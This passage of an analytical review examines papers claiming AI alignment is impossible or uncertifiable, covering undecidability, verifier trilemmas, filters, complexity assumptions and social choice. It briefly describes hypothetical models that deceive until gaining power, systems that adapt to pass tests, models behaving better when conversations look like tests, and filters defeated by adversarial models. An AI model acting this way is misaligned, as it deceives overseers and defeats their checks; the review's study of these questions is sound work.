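2. Real-world tasks are catastrophic, so a useful model must learn catastrophic functions.
3. Universal approximators can represent catastrophic functions.

The second premise, that useful models must learn catastrophic functions, already contains the conclusion that useful models are catastrophic, so the other two premises are unnecessary.

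Yao's evidence for the second premise is adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool a network. In a famous case, researchers changed a photo of a panda so subtly that people saw no difference, and a network classified it as a gibbon. The right answer was still "panda", so the task was stable at that point even though the network wasn't. The example shows that the network failed to learn its task, which doesn't establish that the task forces networks to be unstable.

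The other premises aren't enough without the second. A family of networks that *can* represent unstable functions can also represent a constant, so not every member is unstable. Yao attributes the first premise to Hassler Whitney's theorem about smooth maps from one plane to another. The theorem shows that the singularities of a typical map lie along curves, with special cases at isolated points, and don't fill the plane.

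Yao also calculates that 43% of the inputs to a network with 100 neurons are "catastrophically unstable". The calculation counts inputs close to a boundary where the network's slope changes, but the output doesn't jump there. For example, the function that equals 0 for negative x and x for positive x changes slope at 0, yet moving x by 0.01 never changes its output by more than 0.01. Yao uses a related formula to find that a network is safe only if its complexity, such as its number of parameters, is below about 0.00003. Even a network with one parameter fails this test, so the test can't distinguish dangerous networks from harmless ones.

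In a passage on why networks work anyway, Yao concedes that they can be "functionally useful" and that a random input is unlikely to trigger a catastrophe. These concessions leave only the familiar observation that attackers can often find inputs on which a network fails.

### Trilemmas that don't announce a proof

Raheja and Pochhi claim less than the other papers do. They call their trilemma a theoretical framework and argue that optimizing its three components "can trigger cycles of drift". This doesn't rule out a system that does well on all three, because they argue only that the conflict can happen. They also propose an Alignment Performance Score that combines the components, but the score would be useful for comparing systems whether or not such a system is possible.

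Supporters of the rule of thumb that a system can be at most two of general, agentic and aligned also call it a conjecture and a mental model, and they think new alignment techniques might overcome it. They have real examples for two of the pairs, but for general and agentic systems that aren't aligned, they mostly point to how hard the problem is. One of their examples is out of date, because they described language models as general systems that stay inside a text box, and developers now let such models browse the web and run code for hours. Whether these agents refute the rule depends on how one defines "general", "agentic" and "aligned".

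### How a claim becomes an established result

Later papers don't always preserve these differences. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (Lovén, Do and colleagues, 2026), which has its own theorem about agents that report their confidence, lists "several recent impossibility results" on alignment. One is that no procedure can guarantee representativeness, tractability and robustness together. Another is Gaikwad's trilemma, but the paper omits the disclaimer in Gaikwad's first abstract.

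*EvalSafetyGap* credits the first of these results, which is from Sahoo and colleagues, to Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*. That paper does contain proofs, but they address a different question, which is whether a user can still prompt a model into bad behaviour that training has made rare. *EvalSafetyGap* cites Gaikwad's paper more carefully, using it for related vocabulary and drawing its evidence from the wider literature.

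## Is it impossible to certify that an AI system is aligned?

The best-known arguments that nobody can certify an AI system as aligned start from undisputed theorems, which show that no program can answer certain questions correctly about every other program. Whether a program is aligned is one of those questions, so nobody can build a certifier that works for every program. The theorems don't support the stronger conclusions of several papers, that nobody can certify any general AI system or even that no such system can be aligned.

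### Questions that no program can answer about every program

You can find out that a program stops by running it, but you can't find out this way that it never stops, because a program that has run for a year may stop tomorrow. The halting problem is to write a checker that takes any program and its input and always answers correctly, in a finite time, whether the program will stop. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no such checker exists. The proof works like Panigrahy and Sharan's, with a program that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts. (Getting hold of its own code is easy for a program. As Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) point out in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, it can copy the code from the computer's memory.)

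A question is undecidable if no program can answer it correctly in every case. In 1953 Henry Rice proved that nearly all questions about what programs do are undecidable. His theorem covers every property that depends only on what a program outputs for each input, as long as some programs have the property and others lack it. It doesn't cover properties of the code itself, such as its length.

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016; published in a journal in 2021) argues that no checker can recognize every harmful program. For any program P, one can write a new program that runs P in isolation and then does something harmful. The new program harms people only if P stops, so such a checker would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

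### From every program to one program

Every checker fails on some program, but which program depends on the checker, and another checker may handle it easily. For any single program, either the checker that always answers "stops" or the one that always answers "runs forever" is right, though nobody may know which. Undecidability is therefore a property of infinite collections of programs, never of a single program. To learn about one program, people can look for a proof specific to it.

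An example from Alfonseca and colleagues shows the difference. A busy beaver is a very simple program that leaves the most marks on its tape before stopping, among all programs with the same number of internal states. Whether a program is a busy beaver is undecidable in general. When they wrote, about 40 five-state programs were still unresolved, and they argued that inspecting a superintelligence would be harder still. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled every remaining five-state program and confirmed that the 1989 champion, which stops after 47,176,870 steps, can't be beaten, though the general problem remains undecidable.

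Alfonseca and colleagues extend the argument from programs in general to superintelligence by assuming that a superintelligence must be able to run any program, and they conclude that nobody can compute whether it will do harm. But a system can run any program and still have limits that are easy to prove. For example, a website could run whatever program a visitor sends but be able to reply only with a number between 0 and 100. It is easy to prove that this website will never reply 101, even though nobody can predict all of its replies.

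Their definition of containment is also strict, because it requires a control that stops the machine when it would do harm and lets it run otherwise. A control that blocks whatever it can't show to be harmless fails this definition, even though it keeps everyone safe. They grant that engineers can verify restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, but think they can't verify a superintelligence, because it is written in a general-purpose programming language and takes the state of the world as its input. The language is no obstacle, since programmers write sorting programs in the same languages and prove that they sort every list. The input is a bigger problem, because nobody has a complete mathematical description of the world.

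In *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2026) claim to prove, using the halting problem, that perfect alignment is "mathematically unattainable". But undecidability only limits what a checker can recognize. An aligned system could exist and be in daily use even if no checker could recognize every aligned system.

An earlier version, *Neurodivergent Influenceability as a Contingent Solution to the AI Alignment Problem* (2025), also appeals to Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Gödel proved that any consistent set of axioms that a program can list and that is strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues argue that a general AI will come across such statements and have to decide by rules of thumb, with unpredictable results. But a system can leave a question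 open, and its designers can often prove what it will do without knowing the answer. Gödel's theorem does imply that some safe programs can't be proved safe from a given set of axioms, so a designer who insists on a proof has to do without those programs.

Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues consider misalignment inevitable, so they propose using many AI agents with different goals to keep each other in check. In the earlier version of their paper, they argue that the chance of all agents turning harmful at once falls exponentially with their number. If five agents each have an independent 10% chance of turning harmful, the chance that all five do is 0.001%, but the chance that at least one does is 41%. Their experiments don't show whether the others could stop it, because they measured how much agents changed their opinions in ten debates, not whether the group prevented any harm.

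### Systems that come with a proof

Melo and colleagues accept that no checker can judge every AI system and propose building systems that don't need one. A designer starts with a few components that provably have some property and combines them only in ways that provably preserve it. Suppose the property is stopping within a known number of steps. If one component takes at most 5 steps and another at most 7, running both takes at most 12, and repeating the pair 100 times takes at most 1,200. A designer can build infinitely many systems this way, each with a proof. An ordinary neural network can be built this way because it performs a fixed number of simple operations, such as additions and multiplications, for each input.

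If a system always stops, a designer can add a filter. Melo and colleagues assume a "judge", a program that takes an input and an output and decides whether the output is acceptable. The system passes its answer to the judge, and if the judge rejects it, the system gives a standard reply that the judge is known to accept. The whole system then satisfies the judge on every input, whatever the network inside it outputs. The filter adds computing time and discards some answers.

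Loops can break this guarantee. A chatbot produces text piece by piece until it produces an end marker, and nothing ensures that it ever will, so developers also set a maximum length. An agent runs the chatbot in a larger loop of acting and checking the result, and this loop needs a limit too. Melo and colleagues suggest a step counter that forces the system into a final state. They also suggest subtracting a penalty that grows over time from the system's reward, so that continuing eventually stops being worthwhile. The penalty is much weaker than the counter because it works only if the system actually maximizes that reward.

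The paper's title is slightly too strong, because alignment can be undecidable even for programs that always halt. For any program P, we can write a second program that reads a number n, runs P for n steps, and gives a harmful answer if P has stopped by then and a harmless one otherwise. This second program halts on every input, but it is harmless on all of them exactly when P never stops. A checker that could decide whether such programs are harmless would therefore solve the halting problem.

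The question becomes decidable if the input is also limited. If every input has L bits, there are 2^L possible inputs, and a verifier can in principle try them all. A fixed limit on the number of steps has the same effect, because a program can read only so much of its input in that many steps. Melo and colleagues consider around 2^80 steps or states tractable, which is enough to check every ten-character message at 8 bits per character. Messages of 100 characters would need 2^800 checks, or about 10^240, so for realistic inputs a designer needs a proof or a filter instead of an exhaustive search.

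### Systems that rewrite themselves

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, grants that a verifier can check one fixed, finite system, at least in principle, but argues that a truly general AI would rewrite its own code, so the certificate would soon describe a system that no longer exists. A verifier also cannot prepare for every finite system that might come next, because no algorithm can decide, for every logical statement, whether it holds in all finite structures, as Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950.

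Gumbau Mezquita's main theorem concerns a fixed rule that turns each program into its successor. If the rule turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one and meets a few technical conditions, then no algorithm can decide for every program whether applying the rule will preserve its status as safe or unsafe. The proof applies Rice's theorem to the property "safe before the change if and only if safe after it".

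Both theorems are again about every case at once. No algorithm can judge all statements about finite structures, but people can still prove particular ones, such as that a certain program sorts lists of any length. Gumbau Mezquita wrongly concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate. For a counterexample, call a program safe if it always outputs a number between 0 and 1, and suppose each change turns an output v into v/(1 + v), except that 0 becomes 5. The program that outputs 0 is safe but becomes unsafe at the first change, so the theorem applies to this rule. A program that starts at 1 goes on to 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on without ever settling, yet we can prove it will always be safe, because v/(1 + v) is between 0 and 1 whenever v is positive.

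A designer can get the same kind of guarantee with an existing technique called proof-carrying code, which requires the system to attach a proof of safety to every change it wants to make. A small, fixed checker accepts changes with valid proofs and rejects all others. If the first version is safe and the system can't alter the checker, every later version is safe too. Gumbau Mezquita objects that this would block safe actions whose proofs are too long. Another option is to allow only a short list of changes. Gumbau Mezquita concedes that the theorem may not apply to such a system, though the system would lose some ability to improve itself. How much either restriction would limit a system is an engineering question that undecidability doesn't answer.

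Gumbau Mezquita also argues that anything able to supervise a general AI must itself be a general AI, which then needs its own supervisor, and so on forever. A proof checker is an exception, because checking a proof line by line takes far less ability than finding it.

### Soundness, completeness and tractability

Agarwal (2026), in *On the Formal Limits of Alignment Verification*, presents the limits of certification as a trilemma. A verifier takes an AI system and answers "aligned" or "unaligned". Agarwal wants it to have three properties:

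- Soundness means that it certifies only aligned systems.
- Generality means that it certifies every aligned system, which logicians call completeness, and that the certificate covers all possible inputs.
- Tractability means that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the system's size.

The original version, from March 2026, describes three barriers, each meant to show that a verifier with two of the properties must lack the third. Logically, these are three proofs of the same claim. "No sound and general verifier is tractable" and "no sound and tractable verifier is general" both mean that no verifier has all three properties, so one valid proof is enough.

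One of the March proofs fails. It relies on swapping two neurons in a network, along with their connections, which changes the network's internal activity but not its output for any input, including new ones. Agarwal argues that the original and swapped networks can still differ in alignment because they may react differently to new situations, but identical outputs rule this out. The evidence cited for this step mostly concerns models that, unlike these two, agree on their training data but differ elsewhere. The proof also never uses the time limit, so it would rule out even slow verifiers that are sound and general, which Agarwal says exist. The May version, retitled *No Certificate for Alignment*, has only two barriers, one about computing time and one about finite evidence.

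A small example shows why computing time is a barrier. Suppose a network takes a number x between 0 and 2. One neuron outputs x, another outputs the larger of x − 1 and 0, and the network outputs the first value minus the second. The network's output must never exceed 1.5. A quick verifier calculates that the first neuron gives at most 2 and the second at least 0. This only shows that the output is at most 2, so the verifier can't certify the network. A thorough verifier checks x below 1 and x above 1 separately and finds that the output never exceeds 1.

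The thorough verifier had to consider two cases because one neuron could be on or off. With 100 such neurons there can be 2^100 cases, or about 10^30. Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that checking even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete, so if P ≠ NP, no exact method is fast on all of them. But the designer doesn't need a method that is fast on all of them. If the designer adds a final step that caps the output at 1, this network's behaviour stays the same and the quick verifier can certify it.

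The barrier about finite evidence is that a verifier can test only finitely many inputs, and two systems may agree on all of those and differ elsewhere. In the May version, Agarwal uses a classifier with a single parameter θ, the cutoff at which its output changes. Classifiers with θ = 0.04 and θ = 0.06 differ only on inputs between those two values. If only one of them is aligned, a verifier limited to queries can't tell them apart until it tests an input in that range, but a verifier that can read θ can do so immediately. Agarwal's theorem about finite evidence therefore holds only for verifiers limited to queries. Developers can read their own models' parameters, although understanding billions of them is much harder than reading one.

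Whether there is a trilemma at all depends on the system and on what the verifier can see:

| What the verifier has to check | Can it be sound and complete if it may take as long as it likes? | Can it also be fast? |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed network whose parameters it can read | Yes, for simple rules, by checking every case | Not on all networks, if P ≠ NP |
| A network with infinitely many inputs that it can only query | No | No |
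| Any program at all | No | No |

Only the first row is a trilemma, because it is the only one where a verifier can be both sound and complete if it is allowed to be slow. In the other rows, soundness and completeness conflict regardless of speed. In every row, a verifier can be fast and complete by certifying everything, but it is then useless. It can also be fast and sound by rejecting whatever it can't quickly prove safe, as the quick verifier does.

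Real language models seem to belong in the first row. Agarwal remarks in the May version that deployed models with a fixed context (a limit on how much text they can process at once) are not Turing-complete. This means they can't carry out every possible computation, so Rice's theorem doesn't apply to them. An agent that saves notes to files and reads them later can get around its context limit, which is another reason to give agents a step limit.

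### What tests can and cannot settle

In Scientific American's *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, the philosopher Marcus Arvan draws a broader conclusion from the fact that evidence is finite. One system might tell people the truth, while another tells the truth until it gains power over humanity at midnight on 1 January 2026 and then lies. Both behave identically before that date. Arvan calls alignment "a fool's errand" because he concludes that no research can show, before it is too late, whether a model will misbehave.

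Tests alone can't give certainty. A model that accepts 100,000 word fragments from a vocabulary of 100,000 has about 10^500,000 possible inputs, and no laboratory can try more than a tiny fraction of them. But tests also can't rule out that a pocket calculator will stop adding correctly in 2030. People rule this out by looking inside and finding no clock. Arvan replies that studying a model's internals also yields only finite evidence, but finite evidence about a mechanism can cover inputs that nobody has tried, as the value of θ does.

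Arvan also claims that misaligned models would probably hide their goals until they could cause harm, partly because infinitely many misaligned goals fit any set of test results. But the number of possibilities doesn't determine how likely they are. If the first has a probability of 0.5%, the second 0.25%, and so on, halving each time, their total probability is 1%. Arvan proposes keeping AI in line as societies do with people, through police, military and social practices, but these also rely on finite evidence about how people will behave.

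Gumbau Mezquita describes a system that passes every test and still misbehaves. If the testers try the inputs from 0 to 100, the system answers those correctly and all larger ones wrongly. When they extend the range, the system changes to match. It can pass every test this way only because the tests are predictable. If a system fails on half of all inputs and the testers pick 20 at random, the chance that they see no failure is about one in a million.

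Random testing can support a strong claim about how often a system will fail in use, but only if the inputs in use are like those in the tests. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, cites evidence that this condition can fail. Deckenbach and colleagues trained models on texts that describe evaluation procedures, and the models then refused harmful requests more often on safety benchmarks. If a model behaves better when a conversation looks like a test, its failure rate will be lower in tests than in use, however many tests are run.

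Großmann also points out that rare failures add up. A system that fails once in a million conversations fails about 1,000 times a day if it has a billion conversations a day. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in a billion, testers would need about 3 billion random tests with no failures.

### What would the certificate say?

Großmann calls alignment unsolvable, but accepts that theorems about the worst case "do not imply that every restricted system or alignment property is hard to verify". Großmann uses "solvable" to mean that someone could reliably build or certify an aligned system for open-ended use, which is a much stronger requirement than certifying one system against one rule.

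For open-ended use, writing the rule may be harder than proving that a system follows it. Melo and colleagues assume that the judge already exists, and say that defining it would be the main difficulty in practice. Agarwal notes that there is no agreed mathematical definition of alignment. A designer can prove that an agent will only take actions from an approved list, but this doesn't prove that those actions are harmless. In Großmann's example, a small group of hackers faces a target that runs on unfamiliar software, and an AI system explains how the software is organized, interprets its logs and adapts some existing code. Each action could be on the approved list, but together they may give the group what it needs to break in.

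## What is left of a hardness result when its assumption fails?

The claim that no exact method can quickly verify every neural network holds only if P ≠ NP. Many claimed limits on alignment depend on similar unproved assumptions. In October 2026, AI systems refuted one of these, the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

### Why most hardness results are conditional

Computer scientists rate an algorithm by how its number of steps grows with the input size n. In polynomial time, the number of steps is at most a fixed power of n, such as n². In exponential time, it grows like 2^n. When n rises from 50 to 100, n² rises from 2,500 to 10,000, while 2^n rises from about 10^15 to about 10^30.

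The standard example of a hard problem is 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether n variables can be set to true or false so that every condition in a list holds. Each condition has the form "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". You can check a proposed answer quickly, but there are 2^n possible answers. NP is the class of problems whose answers can be checked quickly, and P is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time. Every problem in NP can be translated into 3-SAT, so 3-SAT is NP-hard, and a polynomial-time algorithm for it would prove that P = NP.

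Proving outright that a problem is hard requires ruling out every fast algorithm, including those nobody has thought of. Lance Fortnow wrote in *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (Computational Complexity blog, 2016) that the field lacks the tools for strong results of this kind. Researchers instead show that a fast algorithm for their problem would also solve 3-SAT fast, and then assume that 3-SAT is hard.

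What a hardness result can conclude depends on how hard it assumes the underlying problem to be. P ≠ NP rules out only polynomial-time algorithms for NP-hard problems. To conclude that a problem takes exponential time, researchers have used the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999. ETH states that every algorithm for 3-SAT with n variables needs at least 2^(cn) steps, for some constant c > 0. A stronger version, SETH, adds that c approaches 1 as the clauses are allowed to get longer.

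### The refutation

On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced an algorithm that breaks this limit. Anthropic published its own a day later in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). An internal Claude model had found the core of Anthropic's algorithm on 16 October without human input. Both companies wrote their proofs in Lean, which lets a computer check every step. Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted simpler proofs within days, and Cook (2026) reported another simplification a month later in *An elementary refutation of ETH*.

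According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), OpenAI's algorithm needs roughly 2^(fn) steps, where f is a constant times log log n / √log n. As n grows, f eventually falls below any positive constant, so ETH is false. But f falls extremely slowly. With a constant of 1 and base-2 logarithms, it is still 1 at n = 65,536 and reaches one half only at n = 2^256, about 10^77. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, using OpenAI's own settings, that the algorithm tries every answer unless the input has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses (conditions), which is more than any computer could store.

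P versus NP remains open, because the new algorithm is far from polynomial. Even a much better one might not settle it. Suppose someone found an algorithm for 3-SAT that takes 2^√n steps:

| n | 2^√n | 2^n |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | About 1,000 | About 10^30 |
| 400 | About a million | About 10^120 |
| 10,000 | About 10^30 | About 10^3010 |

A problem can stop requiring exponential time and still be impractical to solve. Suppose a new algorithm takes 2^√n steps, where exhaustive search takes 2^n. At n = 400, a laptop could run the new algorithm, while exhaustive search would be hopeless. At n = 10,000, even a computer doing 10^18 steps a second would need about 40,000 years to run the new algorithm.

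### Which results lost support?

Many other results relied on ETH and SETH. For example, ETH implied that it takes exponential time to find the largest clique, a group whose members are all directly connected, in a network of n members. That conclusion has lost its support, but as Fortnow points out, it may still be true.

Some conclusions are now known to be false. The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero, and researchers had conjectured that no algorithm could improve on n² steps by a fixed power of n. Gasarch reports in Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) that Anthropic found one that takes about n^1.9992 steps. Between 15 and 20 other problems can be translated into 3SUM and back, so the conjectured limit is false for them too. Ignoring constants, the new algorithm saves less than 2% of the steps on a list of a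 billion numbers.

Results that rest only on P ≠ NP are unaffected. The new algorithm doesn't speed up every problem in NP. The travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through n cities, can be translated into 3-SAT, but the formula has many more variables than there are cities. If n cities became n² variables, for example, an algorithm that takes 2^√N steps on N variables would still take 2^n steps.

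An assumption can also turn out to be true. In Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026), Fortnow reports that OpenAI released a proof of the unique games conjecture in early October. Results that needed this conjecture now need only P ≠ NP. In 2016, Fortnow had written that nobody was likely to disprove either the conjecture or SETH soon, and he was right about the conjecture but wrong about SETH.

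This record is a reason for some caution about P ≠ NP, but the evidence for P ≠ NP is better. Two years before the refutation, Gasarch wrote that years of failed attempts supported all these conjectures. He was more convinced by a further reason to believe P ≠ NP, that a fast algorithm for 3-SAT would make every problem in NP easy. He knew of no comparable argument for ETH. He now suggests replacing ETH with the weaker assumption that, for some c between 0 and 1, no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(n^c) steps.

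The distinction between "not polynomial" and "exponential" matters for alignment papers that treat the two as the same. Sahoo and colleagues remark that finding the worst disturbance is NP-hard, but this could never have supported their figure of 2^d operations, even before ETH was refuted.

### Yao's Alignment Trap

*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) argues that verifying a capable AI system is intractable. One harmful input proves that a system is unsafe, and anyone can check it quickly, but there may be no short proof that a system is safe. Problems like this, where a "no" answer has a quickly checkable proof, form the class coNP.

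Yao takes any logical formula with m variables and builds a system that reads m true-or-false values. The system acts safely if those values make the formula true and unsafely if they make it false, so it is safe on all inputs exactly when the formula is always true. Deciding whether a formula is always true is coNP-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem in coNP. Verifying that these systems are safe is therefore coNP-complete too.

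This proof is sound, but to show that verification is slow it needs the assumption that P ≠ NP, which Yao leaves unstated. Even if P ≠ NP, the proof rules out only a polynomial-time algorithm that works for every system. In the first version of the paper, Yao claims that verification takes exponential time, which would need something like the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). The refutation of ETH doesn't prove this claim false, because Yao allows formulas of any form and translating a long one into 3-SAT adds variables. But it leaves the claim without a standard assumption to support it.

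At a tolerance of one failure per billion inputs, the theorem doesn't rule out practical testing, although Yao also claims that the result covers realistic safety standards such as this one. The proof works only for tolerances below 2^−m, because a formula that isn't always true may fail on just one of its 2^m inputs. One in a billion is below 2^−m only if m is at most 29, and a computer can try all of the roughly 540 million inputs this allows. If m is 30 or more, the theorem doesn't apply, and enough random tests would probably reveal a failure rate above the limit.

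Yao defends worst-case analysis by arguing that a capable, misaligned system would search for the rare situations in which its safeguards fail. That is a good reason to care about the worst *input* to a system. But coNP-completeness concerns the worst *system* a verifier might face, and developers can choose to build systems that are easier to verify.

Yao disclaims any philosophical impossibility in the first version, but in the second calls alignment through machine learning "a fundamental logical contradiction" and makes the coNP result one of five "pillars of impossibility". The supposed contradiction is that developers use machine learning because they can't list every rule, yet would need the full list to produce good training examples. But people can often judge examples correctly without being able to state a rule, as when they recognise a face.

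The second version also relies on a proof that robustly safe networks have measure zero, so that a randomly chosen network has zero probability of being one. The proof treats a network's safety margin as a continuous function of its parameters, so a network with a margin of 0.2, where 0.1 is required, stays safe under any small enough change to its parameters. The safe networks around it fill a region with positive volume, which contradicts the theorem. In Yao's own simulation, 186 of 50,000 random policies (0.372%) had a hazard probability below 1%. Such policies are rare, but random sampling should have found none if they had measure zero.

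Yao also uses cryptography to argue that no alignment technique can make every system easy to verify. The example is a system that behaves catastrophically whenever a secret pseudorandom function outputs 1, which happens on about half of all inputs. A few random tests would almost certainly reveal that this system is unsafe, without anyone having to break the cryptography.

### Filters and cryptography

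Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) rely more on cryptographic assumptions in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*. They consider a company that doesn't trust a language model and puts a filter in front of it to block harmful requests. The filter's designers can query the model but can't see inside it. Ball and colleagues prove that for some models, any filter that runs much faster than the model will fail to distinguish certain harmful requests from harmless ones. They prove a similar result for filters that check the model's answers, even filters that run longer than the model.

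Both proofs assume that time-lock puzzles exist, which are quick to create but take a set amount of computing time to solve, whatever method is used. Ball and colleagues also give versions for request filters that may take any polynomial time. These versions assume only public-key encryption or one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. However, they require the model to cooperate with the attacker.

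All of these assumptions are unproved. They all fail if P = NP, and they could fail even if P ≠ NP, because cryptography needs problems that are hard in typical cases, not only in the worst case. The refutation of ETH doesn't refute them, since the new algorithm isn't polynomial. An attack on one particular code wouldn't refute the assumption that one-way functions exist, because that assumption is true as long as any one candidate works.

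The filter that Melo and colleagues propose relies on a "judge" that can recognise unacceptable answers. If the assumptions hold, the theorems limit this filter, because no efficient judge exists for some models and some kinds of harm. A company could still block everything it can't show to be harmless, but Ball and colleagues require a filter to let ordinary requests through.

Ball and colleagues show that external filters fail in some cases. They go further and conclude that such filters can't achieve safety, but their theorems don't show this for models in general. They concede that the models in their main proof behave in a contrived way, but argue that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often led to real attacks, such as a theft of over $60 million from Ethereum smart contracts in 2016. This is a good reason not to rely on a filter alone when a model comes from an untrusted source,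 but a developer can't use it to estimate how often a filter will fail on a model that nobody designed to defeat it.

### A limit that needs no conjecture

Aran Nayebi's *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2025) proves a limit that doesn't depend on P ≠ NP or on cryptography. Nayebi models alignment as several agents, both people and AI systems, exchanging messages until they approximately agree about a list of objectives. The minimum amount of communication they need grows with the number of objectives and the number of agents. This limit holds even if the agents are perfectly rational and have unlimited computing power.

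A proof that a task requires a certain amount of communication can avoid unproved conjectures because it counts messages instead of computing steps. Suppose one person rates 1,000 unrelated objectives from 0 to 1, and an AI system must learn each rating to within 0.01. Each guess covers a range of ratings at most 0.02 wide, so the system needs at least 50 possible guesses per objective, or 50^1000 combinations in all. Singling out any one of these combinations takes a message of about 5,600 bits. If messages were shorter, two people with clearly different ratings would sometimes send the same one, and the system could not tell them apart however much it computed.

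But 5,600 bits is only about 700 bytes, less than a page of text. Because the minimum grows in proportion to the number of objectives, it becomes impractical only when the list is enormous. Nayebi therefore concludes that nobody can encode "all human values" and that people have to decide which objectives matter most.

Nayebi's limit is also a worst-case result, meaning that some objectives and some starting beliefs require this much communication. Real preferences are related. If ten underlying preferences determined all 1,000 ratings, the message could be roughly a hundred times shorter. Training on human writing also gives an AI system a good starting estimate of what most people want, so people may need to tell it only the exceptions.

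## Is it impossible to combine many people's values in one system?

Even a system that knew exactly what everyone wanted would have to decide what to do when people disagree. Social choice theory is the mathematical study of such decisions. Its most famous result is Kenneth Arrow's 1951 theorem, and some researchers have concluded from it that developers can't align one AI system with everyone. The theorem is correct, but AI systems can avoid several of its conditions.

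### Arrow's theorem

Arrow considered rules that combine people's rankings of some options into one ranking for the group. He wanted a rule to meet five conditions:

- It works for any rankings that people might have.
- Its result is consistent, so if A is above B and B is above C, then A is above C.
- If everyone prefers A to B, the group ranking puts A above B.
- The group's order of A and B depends only on how each person orders A and B, and not on where anyone puts C. This condition is called the independence of irrelevant alternatives.
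- Nobody is a dictator, whose preferences the group always follows.

Arrow proved that no rule meets all five conditions if there are at least three options. The simplest illustration has three voters:

| Voter | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | A | B | C |
| Ben | B | C | A |
| Cara | C | A | B |

Ann and Cara prefer A to B, Ann and Ben prefer B to C, and Ben and Cara prefer C to A. These majority preferences form a cycle, so majority voting doesn't give a consistent ranking.

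A different rule won't help. If a rule meets Arrow's conditions and also treats all voters and all options alike, independence means it can order two options only by counting how many people prefer each. Ranking the majority's choice higher in a two-to-one vote produces the cycle, and ranking it lower produces the same cycle in reverse. The only other possibility is to treat every two-to-one vote as a tie. But if Ben changes his ranking to match Ann's, A ties with C and C ties with B, so A should tie with B. Yet all three voters prefer A to B, so A has to be above B. Arrow's full theorem also covers rules that favour some voters or options.

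### Three ways out

One way to avoid the impossibility is to drop the condition that the rule must work for any rankings. Suppose people disagree only about how cautious a chatbot should be. Each person has a favourite level of caution and likes other levels less the further they are from it. Economists call such preferences single-peaked, and Duncan Black showed in 1948 that they rule out majority cycles when the number of voters is odd. In the cycle above, every option is somebody's last choice, which can't happen with three levels of caution because nobody ranks the middle one last.

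Cycles seem to be rare in real elections. Adrian Van Deemen reviewed 37 studies in 2014 and counted cycles in 25 of 265 elections, or 9.4%. This is probably too high, because researchers are more likely to study elections with cycles. Nicolaus Tideman and Florenz Plassmann found cycles in only 0.7% of 883 three-candidate contests drawn from real ranked ballots. If voters ranked three options at random, about 9% of large elections would have a cycle. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a theorem by Liu and colleagues that cycles become almost certain as the number of raters grows, but that theorem concerns a mathematical model of preferences, not measured ones.

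Another way out is to use the strength of people's preferences, which Arrow's rankings leave out. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara rate each option from 0 to 10:

| Voter | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | 10 | 9 |
| Cara | 4 | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 14 | 16 | 19 |

The totals put C first, B second and A third, without a cycle. This works only if a 10 from Ann means as much as a 10 from Ben. People can also exaggerate their ratings. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which three people would honestly rate a response 3, 6 and 6. The first person can lower the average from 5 to 4, closer to the 3 they want, by reporting 0. The median stays at 6, so using the median instead removes the reason to exaggerate.

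The last way out is to give up independence, which Conitzer and colleagues say is necessary if a rule uses only rankings and shouldn't give anyone a veto. Many rules then become possible, and they can disagree. In another of their examples, 23 people rank three options:

| Number of people | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C |
| 4 | A, C, B |
| 9 | B, C, A |
| 4 | C, A, B |
| 2 | C, B, A |

The Borda count gives an option two points for each first place and one for each second place, so C wins with 25 points. Instant-runoff voting eliminates C, which has the fewest first places, and A then beats B by 12 to 11. A rule called ranked pairs ignores the narrowest majority in the cycle, A's over B, so B wins. None of these results is a mistake, so whoever picks the rule has considerable power.

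### Does everyone have to get the same answer?

Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, applied Arrow's theorem to RLHF and concluded that no unique voting rule can train an AI system democratically. In Mishra's example, 30% of raters rank three answers in the order 1, 2, 3, while 45% rank them 2, 3, 1, and 25% rank them 3, 1, 2. These rankings form a majority cycle, though Mishra doesn't mention it: 55% prefer answer 1 to answer 2, 75% prefer 2 to 3, and 70% prefer 3 to 1.

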